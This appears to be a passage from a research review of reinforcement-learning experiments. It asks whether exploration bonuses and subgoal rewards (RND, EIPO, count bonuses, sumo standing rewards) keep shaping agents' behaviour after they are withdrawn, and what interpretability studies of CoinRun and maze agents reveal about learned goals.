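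Burda and colleagues tentatively explain the dancing by suggesting that dangerous states are hard to reach, so the agent has rarely experienced them and the predictor is still poor at them. A plot of the bonus over one episode supports this, since the bonus rose sharply when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object. But that episode was the first in which the agent found a torch, and they don't report the bonus during the dancing. The agent may also have danced partly because dying beside a skull does not cut off its future bonuses.

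The agent's critic estimated that there was little task reward left to collect. By that estimate, the agent gave up almost nothing when it danced, even if the game had rewards elsewhere that it had never found. A small bonus would be enough to explain the dancing.

Agents trained on the bonus alone, without any task reward, still found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and one run found 21. To do so they had to pick up keys and open doors, which also score points, so the score rose for a while, but it did not stay consistently high. Burda and colleagues explain that the agent has no incentive to keep interacting with objects once this becomes repetitive. Keys were a means to new rooms for these agents, which apparently stopped collecting them once the novelty had worn off. This is some evidence against terminalization, but it rests on a reading of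 score curves, and nobody tested whether the agents would still fetch a key within easy reach.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, a blog post about the same research, describes other agents that trained on novelty alone, using the next-screen method. In *Pong*, the agent tried to prolong the game rather than win it. In *Bowling*, the agent outplayed agents that had trained on a version of the score, probably because the scoreboard flashes unpredictably after a strike. Neither novelty-trained agent received reward for points, so neither had a task to abandon. Without the flashing, the *Bowling* agent would have had no reason to aim for strikes.

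RND did not solve every problem involving keys. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The exit is behind two doors. To finish, the agent has to leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would bring an immediate reward, and the RND agent rarely did this. It had hardly ever experienced what saving the keys leads to, and Burda and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of incentive to try it. The failure therefore need not reflect an attachment to a rewarded subgoal.

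### Do bonuses help in most games?

*Montezuma's Revenge* is an unusually favourable case for a bonus. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested several bonuses, including RND, on about ten Atari games. Every agent used the same learning algorithm and played for 200 million frames. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent sometimes takes a random action (1% of the time, after an initial period).

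In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the baseline did badly, while the agents with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points. Agents with one of the older bonuses, based on estimated visit counts, reached 5,000. But on five of the six hard exploration games, agents with bonuses did about as well as random actions, and in *Gravitar* random actions did clearly better. The count-based bonus lowered scores in all but one of the easier games. RND only matched the baseline.

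Taïga and colleagues suggest that bonuses do harm by skewing the reward. Results from NoisyNets, another exploration method in their benchmark, support this. NoisyNets adds random noise to the network's weights without changing the reward, and it gave the most consistent results across games. If exploration itself were the problem, NoisyNets should have performed poorly too. This support is limited, because later researchers found that NoisyNets did not consistently help agents trained with a different algorithm.

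The benchmark is somewhat unfair to the bonuses. Taïga and colleagues tuned each one only on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a weight that suits a game with almost no reward is probably too large for a game with plenty. They also used the RND bonus without the separate critic outputs and other techniques that came with it. Their results therefore apply to bonuses whose weight was tuned on one game and then kept fixed, which is how people often used them.

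### A corridor that keeps paying

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) built a small task to show the distraction in isolation in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*. The agent moves around a two-dimensional map and sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it. A spot at the top of the map gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there. A corridor along the bottom contains red circles, which the game places at random at the start of each episode. Because their arrangement keeps changing, the circles produce an RND bonus throughout training.

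Over five random seeds, agents with the RND bonus did worse than agents with task reward alone. The bonus drew them along the corridor and away from the spot at the top.

This could have happened in two ways. Suppose the spot is twenty steps away and γ = 0.99. Going there and staying is worth about 0.99²⁰/0.01, or 82, while staying in a corridor that gives a bonus of b per step is worth 100b. If b is above 0.82, the corridor is the better choice, so the designer has set the bonus too high and even a perfect learner would stay there. If b is lower, the spot is the better choice, and an agent that stays in the corridor has failed to find the better choice. Chen and colleagues describe both problems but do not report the size of the bonus. Neither explanation requires the agent to value novelty beyond the reward it receives for it.

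### How EIPO adjusts the bonus

The designer could avoid the distraction by choosing the right weight for the bonus, but that weight differs between games and may change during training. Chen and colleagues' method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adjusts the weight automatically. EIPO looks for the policy with the highest combined reward among those that earn as much task reward as the best task-only policy. Nobody knows in advance how much task reward the best task-only policy would earn, so EIPO trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses that policy's current performance as the standard.

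The mixed policy trains on the reward (1 + α)rᴱ + rᴵ, where rᴱ is the task reward, rᴵ is the bonus, and α is a number that EIPO keeps updating. Relative to the task reward, the bonus has a weight of 1/(1 + α). The method goes through these steps:

1. It trains the task-only policy on experience that the mixed policy collects, until the objective stops improving.
2. It swaps the roles and trains the mixed policy on experience from the task-only policy.
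3. It estimates how much task reward each policy earns and updates α by α ← α − β[J(mixed) − J(task-only)], where J is the expected task return and β is a small step size.

If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, the bracket is negative, so α rises and the bonus counts for less. If the mixed policy earns more, exploring seems to be helping, and α falls. Using one policy's experience to train the other saves time but works only while the two behave similarly.

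The starting value of α is 0.5, which gives the bonus a relative weight of two thirds. In the earlier example, a policy gave up 0.1 of task reward for 3 more units of bonus. That trade stops being worthwhile only when the weight falls below about 0.033, which requires an α above 29. The weight never reaches zero, however large α becomes.

In the corridor task, α fell for roughly the first half million steps, levelled off as the agent began to find the spot, and rose after about a million steps. EIPO did better than RND and slightly better than training on task reward alone, possibly because some agents trained only on task reward never found the spot.

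### Sixty-one games

Chen and colleagues then trained agents on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per method in each game. To compare two methods, they paired every run of one with every run of the other and counted how often the first scored higher, treating ties as half. The probability of beating task reward alone was 0.49 for RND (95% interval 0.46 to 0.52) and 0.65 for EIPO with the RND bonus (0.62 to 0.67).

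A probability of 0.49 might suggest that the bonus makes no difference. In individual games it made a large difference, in both directions, as these average scores show:

| Game | Task reward only | RND | RND, task reward rescaled | Decaying bonus | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| *Venture* | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,452 | 1,146 |
| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |
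| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| *Elevator Action* | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 | 19,251 | 48,303 |

The third column of scores comes from a variant in which Chen and colleagues also rescaled the task reward to a standard size. They built both the decaying bonus and EIPO on this variant. In *James Bond*, rescaling alone removed the whole deficit while the bonus stayed in place, so the RND agent's low score there apparently came from the two rewards being on different scales, rather than from distraction. In *Elevator Action*, rescaling helped only a little, and the bonus still reduced the agent's score by about three quarters.

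Chen and colleagues tuned the weight by hand, trying five values in each of six games, and no value worked consistently. Even in *James Bond*, which researchers class as easy to explore, a fairly heavy bonus did better than a very light one. A bonus can evidently help an agent learn in ways that are hard to predict from how rare the rewards are.

The decaying bonus had its weight reduced steadily over training on a fixed schedule. This did better than plain RND, but EIPO still beat it with a probability of 0.59, probably because games need different schedules. In most games EIPO raised α over time, which has roughly the same effect as the fixed schedule. In some it lowered α, and in *Carnival* a late fall in α came with a jump in the score.

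In the 30 games where RND beat task reward alone, EIPO scored lower than plain RND, with a median of 1.13 compared with 1.22 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the task-only agent. EIPO was also less reliable with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), a bonus for failing to predict the results of one's own actions. In *Kaboom!*, the screen flashes bright colours when the agent dies, so ICM gives a high bonus for dying. EIPO reduced the damage from the bonus in that game but not in *Enduro*, because it never turns the bonus off completely.

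Of the results in these experiments, the *Elevator Action* result for the decaying bonus comes closest to a sign of persistence. Although the bonus shrank throughout training, the agent ended with less than half the score of an agent that never had one. But the score doesn't show whether the agent was still seeking novelty. The agent may have had too little time left to learn the task, or have settled into a poor strategy it found early on. The bonus may also not have reached zero by the end of training.

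### Bonuses that run out and bonuses that do not

OpenAI claimed in its blog post that RND was "immune to the noisy-TV problem", in which random noise holds a curious agent's attention. The claim holds for random transitions between familiar screens, such as the two rooms, but it is too strong for noise that produces new screens, because the predictor has not been trained on them. The red circles in the corridor are a mild example of such noise.

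In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) measured the effect in *Mountain Car*, a simple driving task, by adding an action that freezes the car and replaces the agent's observation with random numbers. With this action available, RND agents explored 28.0% of the state space, down from 45.5%. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only five runs and their results varied a lot, but it suggests that RND is not immune to this kind of noise.

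Hou and colleagues propose rewarding learning progress instead. One network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The bonus is the estimated old error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. If the log error on a learnable event falls from 2.0 to 1.2, then to 1.0, and stays there, the bonus is 0.8, then 0.2, then zero. If the log error on a noisy television stays at 3.0, the bonus is zero from the start, apart from fluctuations.

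They tested this with handwritten digits, where one digit always led to the same image and another led to a random one. The bonus for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. A rival method meant to estimate and subtract the noise took about 400 steps to reach zero, and gave the two digits different bonuses until then. When Hou and colleagues added the noisy action to *Mountain Car*, the learning-progress agents lost only 12.4% of their coverage. But without noise, they covered 76.5% of the state space and four of the six rival methods covered more, so the protection against noise may reduce exploration when there is none.

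A bonus that has fallen to zero can rise again. When the learning-progress agent entered an unseen part of *Montezuma's Revenge* after about 20 million steps, its bonus rose sharply. If an agent resumes exploring after a quiet period, an experimenter would need to check whether the bonus has returned before calling the behavior a relapse.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, October 2026) examines which behaviour various bonuses favour when the agent optimises them perfectly. Its main example is a machine with an alarm that will ring either once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display blank. Play keeps the display showing digits and random colours but does not reveal whether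 the alarm will ring. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, including the odds of each colour, so it learns nothing by watching.

A bonus for surprise still favours play. Each new colour is a fair coin toss, so it carries one bit of surprise however many colours the agent has seen. The display changes on every second step, so at γ = 0.99 its colours are worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50 bits, all of which the agent gives up if it chooses inspection. A bonus for empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it will observe, also favours play, because the agent can keep changing the digit.

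Information gain, by contrast, is limited by how much the agent has left to learn about the machine. Under the starting probabilities that Viteri and colleagues chose, the agent is missing one bit for whether the alarm will ring and, on average, one more for when. Once it has these two bits, the bonus ends. With any discounting, the best policy is to inspect, since that brings the information sooner. Without discounting, inspecting and watching the alarm are equally good, because an agent that watches long enough will almost certainly get the same two bits.

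Count bonuses fall in between. A bonus of 1/√n shrinks with every visit, but the total keeps growing, to about 19 after 100 visits and about 199 after 10,000. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for their count bonus, the best policy skips inspection whenever the agent sums its bonuses over at least 64 steps. Their agent has nothing else to earn, so even a tiny bonus affects which policy is best. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which an agent eventually left a loop as its count bonus faded. That agent discounted the future and could earn a task reward by leaving, so a bonus of 0.01 per visit was too small to make staying worthwhile.

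| Bonus | What it rewards | What remains when there is nothing left to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | Rarely seen states | A shrinking amount per visit, with no limit on the total |
| Next-screen error or surprise | Unpredictable outcomes | A steady amount wherever outcomes are random |
| RND | Screens unlike those seen before | Little for familiar screens, but more as long as noise produces new ones |
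| Learning progress | Falling prediction error | Close to zero |
| Information gain | Changes in belief | Zero |

A bonus that runs out can still favour the less informative experience. Viteri and colleagues give an example with four unknown bits, where one option reveals all four at once and another reveals three of them in stages. Two bonuses that reward how much beliefs change favour the second option, because its several small changes add up to more than the single large change. All these results concern perfect optimisers in very simple worlds, and Viteri and colleagues trained no agents.

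### When exploring stops helping and when it stops paying

Researchers often describe agents that keep exploring after it stops helping with the task as distracted or overly curious. Those words can apply whether or not exploring still earns a bonus. Continued exploration would suggest terminalization, meaning that exploring had become a goal in itself, only if the bonus had also stopped.

The clearest cases here all belong to the first situation. The doorway in *Montezuma's Revenge* and the moving circles in the corridor gave a steady bonus, and the skulls probably did too. A designer can fix such cases by changing the reward, as EIPO does, and the improvement suggests that the agents had been following the reward. Low scores in the Atari comparisons are weaker evidence for either situation, since a bonus can lower a score just by slowing learning.

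Telling the situations apart would take little extra work, because the training system already computes the bonus at every step. An experimenter could record it alongside the agent's behaviour and check whether the skull dance still earns anything. RND's separate critic outputs would also help. Burda and colleagues used the task output to judge when the agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, and the bonus output could similarly show whether the agent still expected a bonus from the skull. If the recorded and expected bonuses were both near zero and the agent kept jumping, the bonus would no longer explain the behaviour.

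## Experiments that take the subgoal reward or bonus away

The most direct way to find out whether an agent explores only for the bonus is to remove the bonus and watch what the agent does. Few experiments have done this. Most of those below removed a bonus or a subgoal reward to improve the task score, and the researchers usually measured only the score afterwards. A low score is ambiguous, as it was in Chen and colleagues' runs with a decaying bonus, because an agent can play badly without seeking novelty.

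### Freezing the network or training on

A frozen policy usually can't respond when a reward ends, because it doesn't observe reward. Testing it on unfamiliar levels, such as a maze whose door is already open, can still be informative. If the frozen agent detours to the key in that maze, and a second agent that never received a key reward goes straight to the door, the key reward probably caused the detour. But this comparison can't show that the key has become an end in itself.

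Some agents are an exception because they receive reward as an input. The Atari agent in *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) receives its previous bonus and task reward along with the screen, so a frozen copy of it could change its behaviour as soon as the bonus stopped.

If training continues, the comparison with an agent that never received a key reward is essential, because some agents go for keys anyway. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time a locked door blocked its way. In other mazes, a key that opened nothing and earned no reward still systematically influenced the agent's behaviour. If an experimenter had first rewarded this agent for keys and then stopped, that influence could easily have looked like a persisting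 goal.

The comparison agent may fail to learn the task, because designers tend to add bonuses where the task reward is hard to find. One solution is to train the comparison agent on the other agent's experience with the bonuses removed. Another is to give both agents recordings of skilled play.

A withdrawal can also be incomplete, because many algorithms store past experience in a buffer and train on random samples from it. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that these algorithms usually calculate the bonus when the agent collects the experience, and store it. If the buffer holds the latest million steps, half the samples still contain an old bonus half a million steps after the experimenter sets the bonus to zero. The agent therefore keeps training on the withdrawn bonus unless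 the experimenter clears the buffer or recalculates the rewards in it.

### How an old bonus lingers in value estimates

Tabular Q-learning keeps a separate estimate of the return from each action in each state. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards a new target:

Q ← Q + 0.1 × (target − Q).

Once the target no longer includes the bonus, each update shrinks the bonus's remaining contribution by 10%, so it halves in about 6.6 updates and falls below a tenth of its original size after 22.

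These figures apply to the action that earned the bonus directly. The estimates for earlier actions take longer to correct, because each is updated toward the estimate for the next step, which is itself out of date. Suppose the key lies five moves down a corridor and the agent keeps walking to it. After n trips, the share of the leftover remaining at the first move equals the chance of fewer than five successes in n tries, each with a one-in-ten chance of success. That share falls below half after 47 trips and below a tenth after 78.

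A leftover estimate does not shrink in states the agent never revisits. If the agent learns to go straight to the open door, it stops visiting the key, and the old estimates near the key stay as they were. An experimenter who later starts the agent beside the key may see it go to the key long after the reward ended. Repeating that start with learning switched on would help show whether a stale estimate is the cause, since a stale estimate should fade within a few dozen trips.

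The leftover also has to differ between actions to affect behaviour. If the old bonus raised the estimate for every action in a state by the same amount, the best action would stay the same, as it does with potential-based shaping.

These figures apply only roughly to neural networks, which share weights between states, so an update in one state can correct an estimate in another or make it worse. In an actor-critic agent, the critic's estimate may also be correct for some time before the actor's behaviour changes.

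### Stopping exploration in a taxi game

Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, came closest to a withdrawal test with frozen learning. They used tabular Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1. The bonus was 0 the first time the agent tried an action in a state and −1 every time it repeated that action there.

Two learners used this bonus in different ways. One added it to the task reward and kept a single table of values. The other kept a table Q for the task reward and a table U for the bonus, and chose the action with the highest Q + κU. Setting κ to zero makes the second learner act on the task values alone.

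In a goal-only version of Cliff Walking, Morere and Ramos set the bonus weight to zero after 30 episodes and stopped all learning. The two-table learner kept performing well, while the one-table learner's returns dropped sharply. When they switched exploration off after 20 episodes and back on ten episodes later, both learners kept improving at a similar rate.

The other game was Taxi, in which the agent drives around a 5 × 5 grid, picks up a passenger and delivers them. The agent gains 1 for a delivery and loses 0.1 for each attempt to pick up or drop off in the wrong place. Exploration and learning stopped once the agent had scored above 0.1 in five test episodes in a row.

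| Learner | Runs that reached the target | Average episodes needed | Average return afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tables | 9 of 10 | 111 | 0.08 |
| One table, bonus added to the reward | 9 of 10 | 242 | −33.26 |
| No bonus, occasional random actions | 0 of 10 | – | – |

If the return is a plain sum of rewards, a score of −33.26 means the agent made more than 330 wrong pick-ups or drop-offs in an average episode. The small grid doesn't have that many different mistakes to make, so the agent must have repeated some of them many times. Morere and Ramos attribute results like this to parts of the bonus that remain in the learned values, and warn that such agents may over-explore. But over-exploration doesn't seem to explain this score, because the bonus had penalised this kind of repetition.

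Freezing the table probably caused much of the damage. During training, each time the agent repeated an action, that action's estimate fell, until another action had a higher one. Once learning stopped, an agent that tried an impossible pick-up stayed in the same state with the same estimates, so it tried again. The agent may have passed five tests first because each episode starts in a random place and the table worked from only some of them.

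The bonus would also eventually have stopped favouring novelty. Once the agent has tried every action in every state, each further step reduces the total reward by 1, so the best plan is to finish quickly. The frozen table was therefore bad because it was unfinished, not because the agent had come to value novelty.

The agent without a bonus never reached the target, so it can't serve as a comparison. The learner with two tables is a reasonable substitute, because it explored with the bonus but kept the bonus out of its Q table. Morere and Ramos measured only the return after exploration stopped. They could also have counted the different states the agent visited, or let it keep learning without the bonus to see how soon it recovered.

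### Wrestlers that stop earning rewards for standing

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) phased out subgoal rewards during training. Simulated humanoid and four-legged agents competed in games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks, receiving a reward of 1,000 for winning and −1,000 for losing. Agents that began with random movements almost never won, so at first they also received a reward at every step for basic skills. In sumo, these skills were standing and staying near the centre of the ring.

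The reward at step t was

rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ)R,

where sₜ is the reward for basic skills and R is the result of the match, which counts only on the last step. The weight α fell steadily to zero over 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 for penalty kicks. With 409,600 steps in a round, the sumo agents received some reward for standing over about 205 million steps. The phase-out typically took up 10–15% of training.

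Bansal and colleagues compared these agents with others that kept the full reward for basic skills throughout. In sumo and penalty kicks, the agents whose reward had ended won clearly more often, over 800 games per comparison. Among the agents that kept the reward, those in sumo only stood and moved towards the centre, and the defender in penalty kicks learned to stand but not to defend.

The permanent reward is enough to explain the standing. A humanoid received 5 for each step it stayed upright, and the discount factor was 0.995, so standing forever was worth 5/0.005, or 1,000. Leaving out the smaller terms, an agent that stood until it won at step t would get

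1,000 × (1 − 0.995ᵗ) + 1,000 × 0.995ᵗ = 1,000.

Winning therefore added nothing to the value of standing forever. Both agents lost 1,000 if the match ended in a draw, but this penalty was a weak incentive in a long match. In a 500-step match, standing until the draw was still worth about 837. These agents were pursuing the reward they received, as in the flat-bonus loops.

The agents whose reward had ended provide the more relevant evidence, but Bansal and colleagues did not measure how much they still sought the old subgoals. In one run, a sumo agent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring so that its charging opponent would miss. This suggests that it did not strongly seek the centre, at least when leaving it helped to win, but it is only one anecdote. The comparison agents kept the subgoal reward, so they show the effect of removing it but not how much of its influence remained.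 Measuring that would require agents that never received the reward, and Bansal and colleagues found that such agents could not learn these games.

In one test without an opponent, a humanoid trained for sumo had to stay upright in gusts of wind, which it had never encountered before. At the weakest force it lasted 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk. At the strongest it lasted 123 steps, compared with 95. The sumo agent could evidently still stand well after the reward for standing had ended. However, falling over loses a sumo match, so standing was still useful, and the result measures the agent's balance, not whether standing persisted as a goal.

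Closeness to the centre would be a better measure. Someone could put the sumo agent alone in the ring, away from the centre, and see whether it walks back. Bansal and colleagues released their trained policies, so this might not require new training. A return would still be ambiguous, because the centre is a good place to wait for an opponent.

*CompetEvo* (2024) also reduces its reward for basic skills linearly to help agents learn to fight. The missing comparison may now be easier to make in other competitive tasks. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) reports that, in simulated drone races, agents trained in competition on sparse rewards won 91.17% of their races on average, more than agents with rewards at every step. An experimenter could reward other drones for following a set line, phase that reward out, and check whether they cut corners as readily as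 drones that never received it.

### Policies that never received the bonus

Several researchers have avoided the problem of leftover bonuses by training two policies, one that explores to earn the bonus and one that learns from the task reward alone. The second policy was never trained on the bonus, so testing it is not a withdrawal test. But it is close to the comparison agent needed for a withdrawal test, because it learns from the exploring policy's experience.

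Whitney and colleagues' version has a task policy and an exploration policy. During training, it picks actions that score highly under both, and for evaluation it uses only the task policy. They tested it on a 40 × 40 grid with a single goal. They gave every learner 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy to make the goal easy to find.

A learner with no bonus soon found the best route and went to the goal in every episode. A single policy trained on the task reward plus a count bonus kept exploring new states, though it had enough data to reach the goal. The separate task policy learned as fast as the learner with no bonus, even though its training system explored far more of the grid than the single policy did.

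So experience of exploring doesn't by itself produce a policy that explores. The score is fairly good evidence about behaviour here, because discounting lowers it for every detour to new states. However, Whitney and colleagues never withdrew the single policy's bonus. Withdrawing it in the same grid would be a natural next step, since the recorded play already solves the problem of a comparison agent that can't find the goal.

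With the bonus, the single policy did much worse than an agent without one on two of the four original control tasks and about the same on the other two. Whitney and colleagues also tried keeping separate value estimates for the task and the bonus while training one policy on their sum, but this never did better than adding the rewards together. Separate estimates apparently help only if the agent can also act on the task estimate alone.

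Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, similarly trained an "exploitation policy" on task reward alone, using data from a policy that also received bonuses. In one experiment, the exploring policy received only a count bonus and never scored well on the task, but the exploitation policy still learned from its data to solve DeepSea, a 10 × 10 grid game.

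Their other game, Hallway, shows why a withdrawal test needs a comparison agent. The agent starts at the left end of a corridor and must reach a goal 10, 20 or 30 cells away. It gets a reward of 1 when it first reaches the goal and another 1 for every ten steps it stays there. Each step spent moving right or waiting reduces its reward by 0.01. An episode lasts twice as many steps as the distance to the goal. Most agents that received a bonus learned to reach the goal, then moved back and forth between the goal and the cell to its left.

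Some of the exploitation policies did this too, although it looks like movement left over from exploring. The scores are consistent with this. With the goal ten cells away, the agent earns 1 on arrival and loses 0.10 on the way. If it then alternates between left and right, it loses another 0.05 over the remaining ten steps, for a total score of 0.85. The table gives the same calculation for each distance, along with the average scores of the exploitation policy that learned alongside a count bonus.

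| Cells to the goal | Return for staying at the goal | Return for moving back and forth | Average score, corridor ends at the goal | Average score, corridor continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 2.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 3.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

Four of the six averages are within 0.01 of the return for moving back and forth. An average over five runs could match by coincidence, but Schäfer and colleagues also observed the movement directly. They suggest that agents rarely discover the benefit of staying because each step of waiting brings a small penalty. The exploitation policies never received a bonus, so a leftover bonus can't explain their movement. Without this comparison, an experimenter who withdrew the bonus from the other agents might have concluded that they had come to value moving around.

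*Never Give Up* trains one network to represent 32 policies. The network takes as input β, the weight of the exploration bonus, which ranges from 0 to 0.3 across the policies. Part of the bonus resets every episode, so it never runs out. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write that exploration learned this way "cannot be easily turned off", because it is built into the value function. They therefore include a policy with β = 0, which trains on task reward alone, and use it for all their reported scores.

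The difference was greatest in *Pong*. A network with a single policy, which always received the bonus, scored −9.4, while the zero-bonus policy (β = 0) in the network with 32 policies scored 19.6. The similar agent without any bonus scored 20.9. The zero-bonus policy therefore played well even though it shared all its weights with policies rewarded for novelty.

In *Breakout*, the zero-bonus policy scored 533, while the agent without a bonus scored 838. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest that the features the network learned for exploring still slightly interfere with the task. But the network with a single policy, which received the bonus throughout, scored 864, so the bonus can't have been very harmful in this game. Fitting 32 policies into one network seems a more likely cause of the zero-bonus policy's lower score than leftover novelty-seeking.

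They also compared the settings β = 0 and β = 0.3 in several games. Final scores were similar in *Q\*bert* but differed a lot in *Pitfall!* and *Beam Rider*. They compared only scores, though they did count rooms in *Pitfall!*, where the agent explored an average of 46 per episode. The same count at β = 0 would show whether novelty-seeking carries over from one setting to another.

### Novelty first, then the task

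Some agents train first on a reward for novelty alone and then on a task. This procedure removes the novelty reward while training continues, though researchers use it to speed up learning. *URLB* (2021) standardizes it as a benchmark. An agent first controls a simulated walker, four-legged robot or robot arm and trains only on an intrinsic reward. It then trains on one of twelve tasks, and the benchmark measures how efficiently it adapts.

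Novelty-trained agents can adapt quickly. *APS* (2021) describes a form of pretraining that improved a standard Atari agent's results by 106% on 26 games, after 100,000 steps of training with task reward. It also cites a 2021 study by Campos and colleagues to show that a count-based bonus works well for pretraining. Gains this large after so little task training would be surprising if the agents had kept a strong drive for novelty that conflicted with the task.

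But in many Atari games, seeking novelty doesn't conflict with scoring points. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained their agent without any task reward, and it still got above-human scores, on average, in five games where points are easy to get. An agent that kept seeking novelty after the bonus ended might therefore score well, and its score wouldn't reveal that the novelty-seeking had persisted. The test would need games like *Pong*, where the bonus hurts performance, or a direct count of the places the agent visits.

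A direct count would also have to start before the bonus is withdrawn. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) sampled 50 runs from saved copies of each agent at four points in pretraining. With several methods, agents discovered many different states over the course of training, but their policies at any one time often stayed in a small area. If such a policy still stays in a small area after task training, it hasn't lost a habit of exploring widely, because it had none when the bonus stopped. Continuing the same sampling into task training, and repeating it with agents that skipped the pretraining, would measure what happens to novelty-seeking after the bonus ends.

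### What early training leaves in the network

Early rewards can have lasting effects even if the agent's goals don't persist. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) examines the effects of changing the training data partway through. On CIFAR-10, a set of labelled photographs, networks that started on different data did considerably worse on new images but about equally well on the training images.

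The proposed explanation is that networks keep "legacy features", which are patterns they learned to detect in earlier data. A network tends to reuse an old feature that is useful enough for the new data, even when another feature would work better. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because an agent's data change as its policy improves. A training method that reduced this effect helped agents generalise in Multiroom, a set of small grid mazes, and in the Procgen games.

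These experiments measured performance, and none of them removed the reward for a subgoal. But the explanation fits Brown and Young's maze agents, which still assigned value to features of an earlier goal after training on a new one. A network that was rewarded for keys might likewise keep its key detector and use it to find doors, because keys and doors often appear close together. In a maze where the key is far from the door, it might then head for the key, even though it is now trained only on doors.

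This would be a lasting effect of the key reward even though the key had not become a goal in itself. It would be easy to miss because the agent could behave normally on every training level. One could check for it by training a fresh network to copy the agent's choices on ordinary levels, then testing both networks in mazes where the key is useless. If only the original goes to the key, its early features are a likely cause. If both do, the agent's ordinary choices at least partly reflect the preference, or the levels themselves teach it. Testing a copy of an agent that never received a key reward would help to distinguish these explanations.

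## What is found inside the trained networks

A leftover key detector and a goal of having keys could produce the same detour, so behaviour may not be enough to tell them apart. Researchers have also read the internal activity of trained networks and altered it to see what the agent does. None of the agents below had been given a reward for a subgoal that was later removed. But the results suggest what a goal might be in such a network, and whether anything there corresponds to the difference between a means and an end.

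### A critic that overlooks the coin

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic had learned to predict the reward from the end of the level, where the agent received it, rather than from the coin.

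Langosco and colleagues also calculated how strongly each pixel influenced the critic. In the resulting maps, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. Such maps are hard to interpret, since a deadly buzzsaw sometimes appears to raise the predicted value, and they concede that the coin might still matter somewhat. Still, the result fits Trinh and colleagues' finding that the agent's features apparently did not capture the coin.

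Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. The critic's output peaked just in front of the wall, where the coin used to be, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The actor had apparently learned to go right, while the critic had learned to assign a high value to positions next to the end wall.

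Langosco and colleagues attribute this to the actor and critic having different inductive biases, meaning that each learns some patterns more readily than others. Their different tasks may be enough to explain it. The critic has to predict how much reward is coming and how soon. At a discount factor of 0.999, a coin worth 10 adds about 8.2 to the return from 200 steps away and 9.9 from ten steps away. The critic must also allow for the chance of dying on the way. The wall is a good sign that the coin is near and the dangers are past. The actor only has to choose the next move, which is usually some way of going right at either distance, so it can do well without detecting the wall.

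*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar division in agents whose actor and critic have entirely separate networks, with each specialising in different information about the environment. In CoinRun, the actor and critic diverged even though they shared a large convolutional network and only their last layers were separate.

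The CoinRun actor and critic disagreed even though no reward had been withdrawn. This complicates the withdrawal test, in which such a disagreement would count against a stale value estimate. An experimenter would need to know how far the actor and critic disagreed about keys before the reward was withdrawn.

The wall test also used a frozen network, and further training would probably shrink the disagreement. For example, if the critic's output is 9.9 at the wall and 7 one step beyond it, the update would treat that step as a loss of about 2.9 and make it less likely. A disagreement that persisted after many such updates would be more surprising than the one in the wall test.

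### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. During this agent's training, the cheese was anywhere in a 5 × 5 region at the top right, not always in the corner itself. In test mazes, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

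Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them. A simple statistical model correctly predicted which way the agent would go 82.4% of the time, using the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese.

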